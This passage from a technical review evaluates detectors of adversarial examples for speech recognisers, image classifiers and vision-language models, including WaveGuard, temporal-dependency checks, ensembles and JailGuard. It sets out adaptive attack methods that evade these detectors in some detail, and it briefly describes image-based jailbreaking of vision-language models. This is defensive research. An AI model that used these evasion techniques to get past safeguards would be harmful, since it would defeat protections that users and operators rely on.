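For the adaptive test, Hussain and colleagues gave the attacker DeepSpeech's parameters, the exact transformation and the random seed that generates LPC's noise. The search used the joint objective described earlier, with equal weight on the transcripts of the recording and its transformed copy, and ran for 5,000 iterations. Each sample could initially change by only a limited amount, usually 500 amplitude units out of 32,768, and the search reduced this limit by a fifth after every success.

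The attacker also needs a gradient through the transformation. For quantisation and filtering, as with JPEG, it was enough to treat the transformation as if it changed nothing. Against LPC, the detector caught every attack that used this shortcut, even when the noise was allowed to be louder than the speech. For a stronger test, Hussain and colleagues wrote versions of downsampling, Mel inversion and LPC through which the attacker could compute gradients.

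The table shows the results of these attacks. Loudness is measured by comparing the noise's loudest sample with the speech's, so a more negative figure means quieter noise. The two success columns give the share of clips that DeepSpeech transcribed as exactly the attacker's phrase.

| Transformation | Starting limit | Mean peak of noise | Loudness (dB) | Success, recording | Success, copy | AUC | Accuracy |
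|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 | 100% | – | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 | 91% | 72% | 0.45 | 50% |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 | 100% | 81% | 0.11 | 50% |
| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 | 100% | 78% | 0.31 | 50% |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 | 34% | 0% | 0.97 | 95.5% |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 | 43% | 0% | 0.94 | 86% |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 | 53% | 0% | 0.92 | 84% |
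| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 | 72% | 0% | 0.77 | 72.5% |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 | 100% | 31% | 0.48 | 50% |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 | 100% | 73% | 0.21 | 50% |

The three simple transformations offered no protection. A detector that flags nothing also gets 50% accuracy. An AUC below 0.5 means the transformation tended to change the transcripts of adversarial clips less than those of benign ones. Evading the filter took barely more noise than attacking DeepSpeech without a detector.

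Mel inversion and LPC did much better. At a noise limit of 500, the attacker never got the exact phrase out of the copy, and completely defeating detection took noise more than six times as strong as it did for downsampling. Hussain and colleagues conclude that an informed attacker can evade the simple transformations with inaudible noise, but needs audible noise to evade Mel inversion or LPC. They prefer Mel inversion for user-facing products because it caught the most attacks at very low false positive rates.

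### How much of the conclusion holds

Hussain and colleagues count a transformation as broken when its AUC falls to 0.5 or below. This standard is generous to the defender, because an attacker needs only one recording that works and can check each one in advance.

The thresholds and benign clips were the same as in the static test, so the errors of Mel inversion and LPC should again all be missed attacks. That gives the following recall:

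| Limit on the noise | Mel inversion | LPC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 45% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0% |

At a noise limit of 1,000, DeepSpeech output the exact phrase for 72 of the 100 recordings aimed at LPC, and the detector flagged only 45. So at least 27 recordings delivered the attacker's command undetected, with less than half the noise at which LPC is considered broken. To evade detection, the transcript of the LPC copy only had to be close to the phrase. Mel inversion looks stronger on this measure because, although it missed 32 clips at the same limit, the command may have failed in all of them.

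Whether people would hear the noise is less certain than the conclusion suggests. Hussain and colleagues report no listening test and instead use a reference level of −31 decibels, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The noise that beat downsampling was at −32.7 decibels, and the noise that mostly failed against Mel inversion was at −29.4, so only 3.3 decibels separate "inaudible" from "audible". Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, treat anything from −15 to −45 decibels as tolerable to the human ear. By that standard, even the noise that fully defeated both transformations would be just about tolerable.

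Neither standard can be right for every kind of noise, because a peak level ignores the noise's frequencies and the speech at that moment. Qin and colleagues confirmed with listeners that their masked noise was imperceptible. The adaptive attacker did not use masking, which might have hidden stronger noise, although noise that people can't hear may also be less likely to survive a transformation modelled on hearing.

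The table also shows only how much noise this particular attack needed. Yang and colleagues had earlier attacked quantisation and downsampling on clips from the same collection, with 90% to 100% success, but they needed noise at −9.5 decibels against quantisation and −20.9 against downsampling. Hussain and colleagues needed only −36.7 and −32.7. Their attack was up to 27 decibels quieter even though it faced coarser rounding and a lower sampling rate. The quantisation figures differ because Yang and colleagues built their noise from whole multiples of the rounding step, so every changed sample moved by at least 256, while the later attack could push a sample just across a rounding boundary. A better attack on Mel inversion or LPC could also succeed with less noise than the table shows, though how much less is unknown.

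Hossen and Hei's results also suggest that an attacker can get past rounding with little added noise. Rounding to multiples of 1,024, about as coarse as WaveGuard's, raised the share of their audio puzzles that a recogniser called Jasper transcribed correctly from 4.4% to 16.4%. When they included the rounding in their attack, the share was 6% and the signal-to-noise ratio was only 0.3 decibels lower. They repeat the finding that attackers need large distortions to get past Mel inversion and LPC, but they did not include either in the five kinds of preprocessing they tested.

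The random noise in LPC favours the detector, if anything. Hussain and colleagues shared the seed, which let the attacker optimise against the exact noise the detector would use. A real system could draw new noise for each recording, so the attacker would need a perturbation that works for most draws. That should take more distortion, but how much more depends on whether an attack tuned to one draw tends to work on another, which they didn't measure. Fresh noise would also make the transcripts of benign recordings vary from run to run, so the threshold might have to rise.

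Hussain and colleagues also made static attacks louder by scaling up perturbations aimed at the undefended recogniser until the peak reached 8,000. Mel inversion and LPC still classified 97% to 99% of the clips correctly. By contrast, static attackers could bypass feature squeezing by raising the confidence setting. The comparison is loose, though, because scaling a perturbation isn't the same as searching for a more confident one.

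WaveGuard suggests that speech is harder to attack than images because the attacker must get every letter of a phrase right in both the recording and its transformed copy, and each letter depends on the sound around it. The filter result is evidence against this as a general explanation, because with the same recogniser and phrases, the attacker needed only 14% more noise to beat the filter than to attack with no detector. The difficulty seems to depend more on what the transformation discards than on the output being a sentence.

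All the adaptive results come from 100 short clips, four target phrases and one speech recognizer, DeepSpeech, so the true rates are uncertain by several percentage points. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between the two groups of transformations.

### Comparing the first half with the whole

Yang and colleagues proposed a detector that cuts the recording instead of compressing it. It transcribes the first half alone and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. DeepSpeech processes a recording in both directions, so its output for the first half depends partly on the second. Ordinary speech is clear enough to be transcribed similarly after the cut, but an attacker fits the noise to the whole recording, so it may stop working on half.

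One speaker says "then good bye said the rats and they went home". Transcribing only the first half gives "then good bye said the raps". One of these six words differs from the start of the full transcript, so the error rate is 0.17. When the attacker's phrase is "this is an adversarial example", the first half gives "thes on adequate". None of the three words matches "this is an", so the error rate is 1.

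Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, this temporal-dependency check had an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Using four fifths of the recording and counting characters instead of words raised the best figure to 0.969. The check also caught every tested example of CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. The tests excluded one-second commands, which are too short for the check to be useful. In 2019, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* still described the check as simple and highly effective against traditional attacks.

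Yang and colleagues tested informed attackers. One attack changed only the first half of the recording and worked on 1 of 50 clips. Another attacked the two halves separately and joined them, but the joined recording no longer produced the target phrase. The most successful attack optimised the whole recording and its opening part together so that their transcripts would match. The table shows the detector's AUC, based on word errors, for different cutting points.

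| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Cut the detector used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.607 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.957 |
| 1/2 | random, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.665 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.653 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.633 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | random, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.785 |

Their own figures are evidence against their conclusion that choosing the cut at random makes the check robust. When the attacker prepared for three cuts instead of one, the AUC against random cuts fell from 0.889 to 0.785, and an attacker could prepare for more.

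According to Hussain and colleagues, the attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) built several cutting points into its objective and fooled the detector every time with very little added noise. They also report that the paper criticized the detector's original adaptive tests as incomplete. A later attack could also defeat WaveGuard, whose adaptive results likewise come from its designers.

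WaveGuard has since become a test for new attacks. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021) used it to evaluate an attack that needs no access to the model's internals, and judged the defense faster and more effective than the temporal-dependency check.

### Making attacks audible without detecting them

In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) share the aim of Mel inversion, but instead of building a detector, they accept that adversarial recordings will always exist and try to ensure that people can hear them. They argue that a limit on the noise makes no sense in practice because an attacker can always replace the recording with someone speaking the command.

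Their system changes what the recogniser receives. It splits each recording into short slices and frequencies, and works out how loud each component must be for a person to hear it. This threshold depends on the frequency and on other sounds, since a loud tone masks quieter ones near it in pitch or time. For slice n and frequency k, the system keeps a component of strength S(n,k) only if

S(n,k) > H(n,k) + Φ

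where H is the hearing threshold and Φ sets how strict the filter is. A second filter confines the recogniser to the approximate range of the human voice, 300 to 5,000 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues then train Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser, on the filtered sound, so that it learns to do without the inaudible parts.

The attacker in their test knew the whole system, including its filters, and could add unlimited noise. Attacks were still possible, but they carried an average of 24.33 decibels of added noise, a figure on a different scale from WaveGuard's relative loudness. With very strict filtering, they could no longer find any adversarial examples, but the recogniser also got worse at ordinary speech.

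Unlike the WaveGuard team, Eisenhofer and colleagues ran a listening test. The 355 participants could easily tell attacks on the new system from benign recordings and from attacks on the unmodified system. This is better evidence of audibility than a decibel threshold. However, their defence requires retraining the recogniser, which WaveGuard avoids. An audible attack also alerts only someone who is in the room and paying attention, whereas a detector can refuse a command that nobody hears.

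### A newer recogniser and a different kind of attack

DeepSpeech and Lingvo are now old systems. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested WaveGuard on Whisper-small, a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser. They used it to clean the recording before transcription and measured how many words Whisper got wrong, so their figures describe recovery, not detection. They list WaveGuard as a single defence, without separating its five transformations.

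All the attacks were untargeted, and none took WaveGuard into account. VMI-FGSM, like PGD, follows the gradient in repeated steps. Muting Whisper adds a short sound that makes the recogniser output nothing. The table gives word error rates for English and character error rates for Chinese.

| Attack | English, no defence | English, WaveGuard | Chinese, no defence | Chinese, WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
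| None | 4.8% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 15.5% | 69.0% | 12.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 55.4% | 80.4% | 57.1% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.5% | 7.6% | 94.5% | 6.9% |
| Feature attack | 75.4% | 57.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |

For Muting Whisper, the recording yields almost no text and the copy yields nearly the right sentence, so a detector comparing the two would flag the recording. The last row doesn't show whether WaveGuard would detect the attack. Both transcripts are mostly wrong, but their errors may differ, in which case WaveGuard would still flag the recording.

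Liao and colleagues devised the feature attack, which bears on the argument for Mel inversion and LPC. It converts the recording into the internal features of a speech model, changes those slightly rather than adding noise to the waveform, and uses a voice synthesiser to turn the result back into sound. Hussain and colleagues had argued that an attack can survive LPC only by changing the phonetic content of the speech, which should make the attack hard to conceal. The feature attack alters the speech itself, but listeners usually didn't notice. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals. When they had no original to compare, they heard no significant distortion in 92%. They got only 5.5% of the words wrong when transcribing the recordings.

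However, Liao and colleagues only garbled transcripts, and making Whisper output a chosen command is much harder. They also didn't optimise the attack against WaveGuard. A targeted attack that included Mel inversion or LPC in its search, with people listening to the results, would be the most direct test of whether those two transformations force an attacker to make audible changes.

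## Disagreement between several models, for speech and for images

The detectors described so far mostly run one model on several versions of an input. Detectors based on ensemble disagreement run several models on the same unaltered input and compare their outputs. The attack then doesn't have to work after compression or filtering, but it does have to work on models that the attacker may not have prepared for.

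The approach therefore depends on how often adversarial examples transfer between models. An example that transfers escapes detection only if the models give the same wrong output, which is harder to achieve than making each of them wrong. If one classifier labels an altered image of a panda as a gibbon and another labels it as a teapot, both are wrong, but the detector still flags the image because the labels differ.

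Adversarial images made to fool one classifier easily fool others, but they are less likely to make the others give the specific wrong answer the attacker chose. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which targeted images transferred to three well-known classifiers 40%, 24% and 11% of the time. A defender can expect rates like these from a static attacker, but an adaptive attacker who knows all the models can optimise against them together instead of relying on transfer.

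### Four speech recognisers in parallel

Zeng and colleagues took their idea from multiversion programming, a software method from 1977. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and compares their results. Two teams rarely make the same mistake, so a fault in one version shows up as a disagreement. Modern airliners use the method in their flight control software.

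The attack targets DeepSpeech 0.1.0, and the detector also runs the recording through three other recognisers: DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. In one example, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and the attacker wants the transcript to read "a sight for sore eyes". DeepSpeech 0.1.0 outputs the attacker's phrase, Google and Amazon transcribe the sentence correctly, and DeepSpeech 0.1.1 outputs "I wish you live".

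The detector first converts each transcript into a phonetic code, so that words with the same sound, such as "write" and "right", no longer count as a disagreement. It then compares DeepSpeech 0.1.0's code with each of the others by Jaro–Winkler similarity. Two characters match if they are the same and stand in roughly the same place. For strings of lengths |a| and |b| with m matching characters, the basic score is

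J = ⅓ · ( m/|a| + m/|b| + (m − t)/m )

where t is half the number of matching characters that come in a different order. Winkler's version adds a bonus if the strings begin alike. Identical strings score 1, but unrelated sentences score well above 0 because they share many common letters. On plain letters, "I wish you wouldn't" and "a sight for sore eyes" score about 0.55. This is why the thresholds that Zeng and colleagues chose for single pairs of recognisers look high, at 0.82 to 0.88.

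With three auxiliary recognisers, each recording gets three scores, which a small trained classifier uses to determine whether to flag it. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 2,400 benign clips from LibriSpeech and 2,400 adversarial clips, 1,800 from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 600 from a genetic attack on DeepSpeech that can insert only two words.

| Auxiliary recognisers | Accuracy | False positive rate | Missed attacks |
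|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

The last row amounts to one false alarm and five missed attacks. Zeng and colleagues also tested the detector on attacks it had not seen, setting a threshold from benign clips alone and allowing up to 5% false alarms. Each auxiliary recogniser, used alone, caught at least 99.8% of the attacks.

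These are the best figures of any detector covered here, but the benign clips were easy. They came from the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, where people read books aloud in good conditions. Another test by Zeng and colleagues suggests that the detector could mistake ordinary noisy speech for an attack. To imitate untargeted attacks, they added noise louder than the speech to 118 ordinary recordings, until DeepSpeech got more than 80% of the words wrong. The detector flagged over 90% of these clips, which they count as a success. But they had not tailored the noise to any model, and a person talking next to a loud machine would produce much the same recording.

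The method can also miss an attack when the attacker's phrase resembles what the speaker said. If the speaker says "turn on the alarm" and the attacker wants "turn off the alarm", the correct and attacked transcripts are nearly the same, so the similarity score stays high. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that an attacker limited to similar phrases can no longer hide whatever command they like in any recording, as was claimed for earlier attacks.

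### Why speech attacks did not carry over

A speech recogniser cuts the sound into short frames, computes features for each frame, turns these into speech sounds or letters, and uses knowledge of the language to assemble a sentence. Systems differ at every stage, even in the length of the frames. A targeted attack has to produce one exact phrase after all these stages, so a small difference between systems at any stage can make it fail.

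Zeng and colleagues tried to make attacks transfer between speech recognisers and failed each time. Following a published method, they first attacked Kaldi, then used the result as the starting point for an attack on DeepSpeech. The finished recordings fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi. Attacking the two versions of DeepSpeech one after the other also failed. In another test, they changed a single setting in Kaldi, and recordings made for the original did not fool the changed version.

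They conclude that almost any second recogniser will do, even the next release of the same program. The results also support a less encouraging interpretation. DeepSpeech 0.1.1 has the same architecture as 0.1.0, so the attacks must have failed because the attacker had fitted the noise extremely closely to one model, with no reason to do otherwise, and not because the models were very different.

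The failed transfer attempts are also weak evidence about informed attackers. Each attempt ran one attack after another, so the later attack could undo the earlier one. The obvious alternative is to attack both recognisers in a single search, with a term in the objective for each transcript. WaveGuard's designers did this for a recording and its transformed copy, and the attack defeated their three simple transformations. Zeng and colleagues report no such attack on the two DeepSpeech versions, although both are open source.

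Google's and Amazon's recognisers are harder to attack because their parameters are secret, but secrecy is a weak basis for a defence. Eisenhofer and colleagues rule out relying on it for their own system because earlier work had shown that attackers can build an approximation of a hidden model, use their full knowledge of the approximation to craft an attack, and transfer that attack to the original. Zeng and colleagues measured poor transfer for the attacks of 2018 and 2019, and it would be risky to assume that attacks on speech recognisers will always transfer poorly.

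### Simulating attacks that fool several recognisers

Zeng and colleagues expected transferable attacks to arrive eventually and tried to prepare for them. They had no recordings of such attacks, but their classifier takes only similarity scores as input, so they made up the scores. They drew a score at random from the benign clips for each recogniser that the hypothetical attack fools, since two fooled recognisers would agree with each other, and from the real attacks for each recogniser that it doesn't fool.

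The detector trained on real attacks caught 99.83% of the simulated attacks that fooled the target and one auxiliary recogniser. It caught only 30% to 65% of those that fooled the target and two of the three auxiliary recognisers. Zeng and colleagues then trained a new version on these harder simulated attacks. It missed about 2% of them and caught all the real attacks and easier simulated ones.

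The false positive rate rose from 0.04% to 3.47%. To catch an attack that fools all but one recogniser, the detector has to flag audio when a single transcript differs from the others, and this often happens with harmless speech.

The simulation is a sensible test of the classifier but weak evidence about attackers. It draws each score separately, whereas a real recording that fooled Google might also shift Amazon's transcript partway towards the attacker's target. It also assumes that no attack fools all four recognisers. If one did, every score would look benign and the detector would have no signal to use.

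### Two image classifiers

Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues built the simplest version for images in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018). They ran two classifiers with different designs and joined their output probabilities into one list, which has 20 entries when there are ten classes. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, to recognize the lists that come from attacks. For CIFAR-10 they paired VGG16 with ResNet50, and each classified about 92% of test images correctly.

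Each attack targeted one of the two classifiers, chosen at random, and altered the image more and more until that classifier made a mistake. About half the images were adversarial. The detector was 91% to 93% accurate on the four gradient attacks, for both digits and photographs. On CIFAR-10 it caught 93% of FGSM images, compared with 20.8% for feature squeezing. It also worked fairly well on attacks it had not been trained on. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on any one gradient attack was 89% to 93% accurate on the others, though one trained only on blurred images was only 67% to 80% accurate.

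The comparison with feature squeezing makes the two-model detector look better than it should. Monteiro and colleagues took the feature-squeezing figures from the original paper, which used a different classifier and different attack settings. Their own accuracy and detection rates imply that their detector flagged roughly 7% to 11% of benign images, against about 5% for feature squeezing. Stopping an attack at the smallest successful change seems more likely to make it easier for this kind of detector to catch, although they argue that it makes the attack harder to detect. An image that has barely crossed one classifier's boundary has probably hardly changed the other classifier's output, so the two will disagree.

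The detector may raise more false alarms on new images. Monteiro and colleagues drew its images from the collections' training sets, which were also used to train the two classifiers. The classifiers would disagree more often on unfamiliar images. If VGG16 and ResNet50 made independent errors at their test rates, exactly one of them would be wrong on about 14% of benign images. Real errors overlap, so the true figure is lower but not negligible.

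No attack in the study targeted both classifiers. Zeng and colleagues noticed this gap and argued that an attacker could adjust an image until the two classifiers gave similar probabilities. They thought transcripts would be harder to match.

### Specialists that must agree

Members of an ensemble can also be trained to specialize in different classes. In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) observed that attacks usually make a model mistake a given class for one of only a few others. They attacked 5,000 training images with FGSM and counted the resulting wrong labels. For each class, they put the labels that accounted for at least 80% of its misclassifications in one group and the remaining classes in another.

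With ten classes this gives 20 groups in ten pairs. Abbasi and Gagné trained one specialist network per group, using only that group's images, and added a generalist trained on all ten classes. Each class belongs to exactly one group in each pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If all 11 vote for the same class, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise it averages the outputs of all 21 networks. It rejects an image if the highest average probability is below a threshold.

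A threshold of 0.5 worked well because rejecting everything below it comes very close to requiring a unanimous vote. When the system averages all 21 networks, ten of them give any particular class zero probability because they weren't trained on it. At least one of the other 11 ranks a different class highest and so gives this one at most 0.5. The average therefore can't exceed (10 + 0.5)/21, which is 0.5.

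Abbasi and Gagné tested their ensemble only on transferred attacks, using adversarial images made with a separate network. FGSM and DeepFool images transferred well to networks that the attacker hadn't targeted. Images from an older, slower attack that searches for the smallest possible change transferred less well. The specialists gave most of the misclassified images low confidence, while a single network and a plain ensemble of five generalists were often confidently wrong. On CIFAR-10, the specialists also lost confidence in some benign images that they had classified correctly.

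He and colleagues, who had also broken an early version of feature squeezing, attacked the specialists on MNIST with full knowledge of the system. They chose a target class at random and minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ J(Fⱼ(x′), y*)

where x′ is the altered image, y* is the target class, J is a penalty that falls as network Fⱼ moves towards that class, and the sum runs over the generalist and every specialist that knows y*. The other ten specialists don't appear in the sum because they can't block a unanimous vote.

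The attack succeeded on every image, although He and colleagues counted a success only if the ensemble's confidence in the wrong class exceeded 0.9997, its average confidence on benign digits. The mean L2 distortion was 3.87, equivalent to turning 15 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Fooling a single network at a comparable level of confidence required a distortion of 3.65, so the twenty extra networks made the attacker's changes only 6% larger.

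The specialists were also weakest against attacks that targeted one of the common confusions, which they should have resisted best. The mean distortion for those 33 images was only 3.06. He et al. didn't attack the CIFAR-10 version, because its networks were too inaccurate to be confident even about benign images.

A likely reason for the small gain is that all 21 networks have the same architecture and are trained on overlapping parts of the same data. They are trained on different lists of classes but probably recognise a "7" by similar features. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020), a later study of such ensembles, reports that attackers with full access succeed considerably less often against them than against a single network or a plain ensemble. That lower success, measured with a fixed attack procedure, is compatible with He and colleagues' result, since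 they let the distortion grow until the attack worked.

### Three unrelated detectors and how attacks transfer between them

He and colleagues also tested whether detectors that were not designed to work together do better in combination. They combined three detectors for one CIFAR-10 classifier. Gong's is a separate network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Metzen's is trained to do the same from the outputs of the classifier's inner layers. Feinman's flags images whose activations in the last hidden layer are far from those typical of benign images. The combination flags an image if any of the three does.

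Their attack turns the three detectors and the classifier into a single model with one extra class, "adversarial". If F is the classifier's list of raw scores and D is the highest alarm score among the detectors, with anything above 0 meaning an alarm, the extra class gets the score

(D(x) + 1) · max F(x).

If any of the three detectors flags an input, the multiplier exceeds 1 and "adversarial" becomes the top class. Otherwise, the top class is an ordinary one. An attacker can therefore use a standard attack to produce any wrong class except "adversarial".

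The attack needed a mean L2 distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the undefended classifier. This increase of about 60% is much more than the specialists achieved, but the distortion is still tiny. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, it changes each one by less than one brightness level.

To find out why combining the detectors helped so little, He and colleagues built images to evade one detector at a time and counted how often those images also evaded the others.

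| Images built to evade | Also evade Gong | Also evade Metzen | Also evade Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector adds almost nothing to the other two, since nearly every adversarial image that fools one of them also fools it. He et al. suggest that this transfer makes the attacker's job easier. That explains part of the result, but about half the images built against Gong's or Metzen's detector are caught by the other, and the combined attack still fooled both with a small change to the image. Low transfer stops an attacker who prepares for one detector, but it doesn't show that inputs which fool both are rare or far from the original.

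Other work on ensembles is more favourable but consistent with this, since an ensemble can make an attack harder without making it hard enough to matter. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes earlier findings that every type of ensemble in one comparison beat single classifiers on adversarial inputs, and that more diverse ensembles were more robust. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) also reports benefits from a particular ensemble design, but notes that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

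### Many resolutions and layers in one network

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds an ensemble from a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan first tested an ordinary ensemble of ten ResNet18 classifiers, which resisted attacks better than any one of them alone. But its accuracy still fell to about 0% when attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, the standard limit for CIFAR-10.

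Fort and Lakshminarayanan then attached a simple classifier to each intermediate layer of a ResNet152 and attacked the network's final output. When the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, most of the intermediate classifiers still classified it as a dog, and the probability of "car" rose only in the last few layers. They point out that such disagreement could be used to detect tampering, but they pursued the harder aim of classifying the image correctly despite the attack.

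Their network receives four copies of each image, at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and small changes of colour and contrast. They then combine the predictions from its layers with a rule called CrossMax, because in a plain average a large error in one layer can override the other layers' predictions. The raw scores below are invented.

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 |
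| Layer B | 4 | 3 |
| Layer C (fooled) | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 3 | 6 |

The average picks "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which leaves A with 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", B with 0 and −1, and C with −12 and 0. Next, it subtracts each class's highest value from all of that class's values, which changes nothing here but in general keeps a class from winning through one outlier. Finally, it takes each class's median, which is 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so "dog" wins. For the layers of one network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the third-highest value instead of the median.

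Three such networks combined had a reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Their reported accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, was about 48%. These results matched or beat the best defences of the time, which train on adversarial images and need far more computation.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that AutoAttack had been too weak to test this defence properly. When they modified the network so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, the original attack code found it only 60% of the time, because the random changes and CrossMax were masking the gradient. They therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average, found adversarial images for that version, and used them against the original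 defence. The table gives accuracy under attack for the publicly released single-network version, on 100 images from each collection.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient steps (PGD) | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| … found on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| … averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| … with more steps and another error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |

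Here the attacker used the defence itself, with one awkward part removed, as the surrogate, and the attack transferred to the full defence. Designers of ensembles rarely consider this kind of transfer.

The first version of this evaluation, which reported nearly zero accuracy under attack, contained a serious error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit of 8 brightness levels to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160 levels. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the error. Zhang and colleagues corrected it, and the table shows the corrected results.

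Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. This doesn't contradict the 13.8%, because the networks differ, and a better attack could lower it further. Some successful attacks also change what people see, according to Fort. He showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of classes, and the audience, like the model, mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two images are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations resembled the target class. But if the effect is more widespread, some of the counted failures are reasonable answers to images that now look different to people too.

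None of these experiments measured detection. Zhang and colleagues' images fool the combined vote, but an image can do that without every layer agreeing, so a detector that flags any disagreement between layers might still catch some of them. It would also flag benign images, because early layers are less accurate than late ones and routinely disagree with them.

### What a second opinion costs

Running several models takes more computing power, but not always more time. DeepSpeech 0.1.0 took 8.8 seconds per clip on Zeng and colleagues' machine, and running version 0.1.1 in parallel added only 0.065 seconds, though it roughly doubled the computation. The online services were slower, with especially long delays from Amazon, and using them means sending every recording to outside companies. The specialist approach needs 21 networks for ten classes and would need 2,001 for ImageNet's thousand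 if no groups coincided. The multi-resolution network is the exception because it needs only one pass.

Disagreement on benign inputs is the harder problem, and a weak second model makes it much worse. When Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi as the only auxiliary recogniser, detection accuracy fell below 80% because Kaldi often mistranscribed benign clips. A defender therefore wants models that are all accurate but make different mistakes under attack. These aims conflict to some extent, because accurate models tend to agree partly by relying on the same features, and those shared features may also let attacks transfer between models.

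A defender can reduce false alarms by requiring several detectors to agree before flagging an input. *HAWKEYE* tested this with detectors that work much like feature squeezing with bit-depth reduction. Requiring two detectors to agree cut the false positive rate from 11% to 7.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 7% to 2.1% on ImageNet. If two detectors with similar rates erred independently, the CIFAR-10 figure would be nearer 1%. Both detectors evidently flag many of the same benign images, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the images. The rule also helps the attacker, who has to evade only one of the two detectors.

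## Transformation tests on models that answer in free text

An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list, and a speech recogniser has one correct transcript to produce. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in free text, so it can phrase the same correct answer in many ways, and its wording may vary between runs even on an unaltered image. Some attackers still want the model to describe the image wrongly. Others alter the image to make the model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse, which researchers call jailbreaking.

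### Why the comparison has to measure meaning

Suppose a pedestrian photographs a traffic light and asks an assistant whether to cross. The assistant answers, "The light is green, so you can cross." The table compares this answer, character by character, with two invented answers to a compressed copy of the photograph.

| Answer to the compressed copy | Edits | Character error rate | Same advice? |
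|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | 34 | 0.92 | Yes |
| "The light is red, so you can't cross." | 5 | 0.14 | No |

A threshold of 0.26, which WaveGuard used for one of its transformations, would flag the harmless "Yes." and pass the answer that contradicts the original.

Detectors for free text therefore compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes for a text or an image, so that inputs with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two lists u and v,

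cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) adapted older detectors to vision-language models, and they performed poorly. Feature squeezing, which compared the captions of an image and its squeezed copy, classified 51% to 65% of images correctly. A vote among five vision-language models classified 57% to 70% correctly. Guessing would score 50%, and the attackers did not know about either detector. Both were baselines for the paper's new detector, though, so the researchers had little reason to tune them.

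### JailGuard: comparing the answers to altered copies

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) stays closest to the original idea. Its detector makes eight altered copies of an input, asks the model to respond to each, and flags the input if any two of these answers differ too much. It doesn't use the model's answer to the original input. For images, it randomly rotates the picture, blurs it or reduces its colour depth. Reducing colour depth is also one of the feature-squeezing filters.

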